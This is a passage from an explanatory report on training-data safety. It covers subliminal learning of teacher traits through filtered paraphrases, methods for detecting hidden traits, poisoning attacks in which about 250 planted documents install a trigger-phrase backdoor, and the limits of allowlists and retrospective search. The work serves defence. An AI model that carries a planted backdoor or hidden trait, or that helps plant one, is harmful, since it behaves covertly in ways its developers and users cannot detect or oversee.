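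Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can also pass a preference from one model to another. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love an animal and then had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded every paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The increase was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

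The student model picked up the teacher model's preference even when the training text contradicted it. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points, though a reviewer who read the data would have expected it to fall.

The effect seems to depend heavily on teacher and student being the same model or closely related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to each model having an internal representation of a trait that other models only partly share. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary text can carry a trait between different kinds of model. But according to Gisler and colleagues, the text in one such experiment still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so a better filter might have caught them.

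Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. In their experiments with open models, it occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on, and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. One model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After subliminal training, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

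If Nief and colleagues are right, the danger is mostly limited to later fine-tuning and is small in pretraining, where developers train the whole model. They couldn't check this for the OpenAI models in the original study because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. A developer that fine-tunes a model on text the same model generated still has reason to be careful, since reading or filtering the text may not reveal the problem.

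Testing the student for the teacher's known trait isn't enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's, so a test for one preference could miss a related one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that traits a model picks up from training on text can also appear in the pictures it generates.

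*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. A teacher model generates data for several tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each task's data. A hidden trait should change every copy in nearly the same way, while useful skills should vary with the task. The developer therefore looks for a direction of change that is consistent across the copies, even if it is small.

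Suppose three copies change by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in one direction, and by 10, 2 and 6 in another. Dividing the average change by its variance gives 150 for the first direction and about 0.6 for the second, so the method selects the first. In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the trait and could suppress it with almost no loss of skill. But it returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. The developer has to exaggerate the change and watch how the model behaves, so someone still has to recognise that behaviour as a problem.

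Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the source of synthetic text and directly testing the teacher model that wrote it may work where inspecting the text fails. A filter log should therefore record which model wrote any synthetic text and what instructions it had.

### A few planted documents

Someone can also plant documents on the web to make models misbehave, usually only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of such an attack depends much more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training data. About 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously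 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be very hard with large datasets.

This makes percentages less reassuring. 250 documents are 0.00006% of 400 million retained documents. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a one in 500 chance of including any of them, and a sample would need 4.8 million documents to have a 95% chance. Whoever checked the sample would also have to recognise them, which is difficult without knowing the phrase. An ordinary test of the model could also miss the problem if the tester didn't know the phrase.

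The experiments show how few documents a model can learn from, not how easily those documents would get past a filter. As a harmless stand-in, the main experiments taught the model to produce gibberish, and a text-quality filter might have removed the planted text. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. The result also doesn't mean that 250 examples are enough to teach any harmful skill, since learning virology is much harder than learning to respond to a phrase.

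### Filtering without naming every harm

A developer can remove harmful content without having identified the specific harm. A filter aimed at a whole subject also catches harmful material within that subject that nobody has listed. An allowlist goes further by keeping only listed sources, such as certain encyclopaedias, publishers and government websites.

Suppose a developer's allowlist keeps 40 million of 400 million documents, and the full collection contains 100,000 documents of an unknown harmful kind. If these are spread evenly across sources, 10,000 remain, so the allowlist achieves 90% recall. However, deleting 90% of the documents at random would do equally well. The allowlist is better than chance only if the harm is rarer in the approved sources than in the full collection. If 2,000 of the harmful documents remain, recall is 98%, but the developer can't measure this for an unknown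 category.

Approved sources are often safer because an editor has at least looked at the text, but they do less to keep out expert knowledge. The biothreat papers that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove came from PubMed, which most people would put on an allowlist. An allowlist also wouldn't stop a model from inferring facts from scattered hints, such as the distances between cities, which are in any atlas.

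Filtering also removes useful text. Young argues that this loss can't be larger than the overlap between useful and harmful documents, so if 1% of the useful documents are also harmful, filtering removes at most 1% of the useful ones. That is true only if the filter never removes a harmless document. Broad filters and allowlists remove harmless documents by design, and the allowlist in the example would discard 90% of them if they were spread evenly.

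A broad filter can reduce a model's general knowledge much less when it covers only one subject. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed about 31 million more documents than the version with a classifier. Most of these were probably harmless, but they may have included dangerous biology that the labels didn't cover. The model trained with the blocklist alone in both phases scored 1.7 points lower on general knowledge than the unfiltered one. That loss may be acceptable for a small open model, despite Wei's worry about usefulness to scientists.

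Even a very broad biology filter would have missed the résumés in CommonPool, so the developer still has to guess which subjects might be dangerous.

### Searching again when a new harm comes to light

A developer can make harms that are unknown today easier to find later by keeping snapshots of its data from before and after filtering. Once someone has described a new category and labelled some examples, the developer can search the retained set for it.

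A search for a new category of harm may not need many examples. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), researchers left toxic text out of a model's training and later treated it as a new category. With a few toxic examples in the prompt, the model could recognise toxic text and did no worse on the categories it had been trained on. Some new harms will be less similar to the old ones and will take more work.

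The computing time is manageable. Classifying all the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model would take about five days at the speed Gowtham and colleagues measured for BERT, or less on several machines.

Stored scores can help a developer choose which documents to read first. Young suggests keeping every model's score for every document and looking at the documents that successive models scored differently. For example, one model might score a document at 0.4 and keep it, while the next scores it at 0.6 and removes it. But if every model scored the new kind of harm near zero, the scores won't help, and the developer will need the documents themselves.

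After someone identifies a new kind of harmful content, the developer can also rerun its old filter on labelled documents of that kind from the original snapshot. This measures the filter's recall on a harm that was unknown when the filter was built. Several such cases would give the developer a more realistic version of the leave-one-out test, because it had actually failed to foresee those categories. The test would still cover only harms that somebody eventually noticed.

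A developer can't always keep everything, because privacy law or a contract may require it to delete files other than CSAM. The search also happens after training. If it finds something serious, the developer can retrain the model or add safeguards to a service it runs itself, but it can't recall an open model from people who have already downloaded it.
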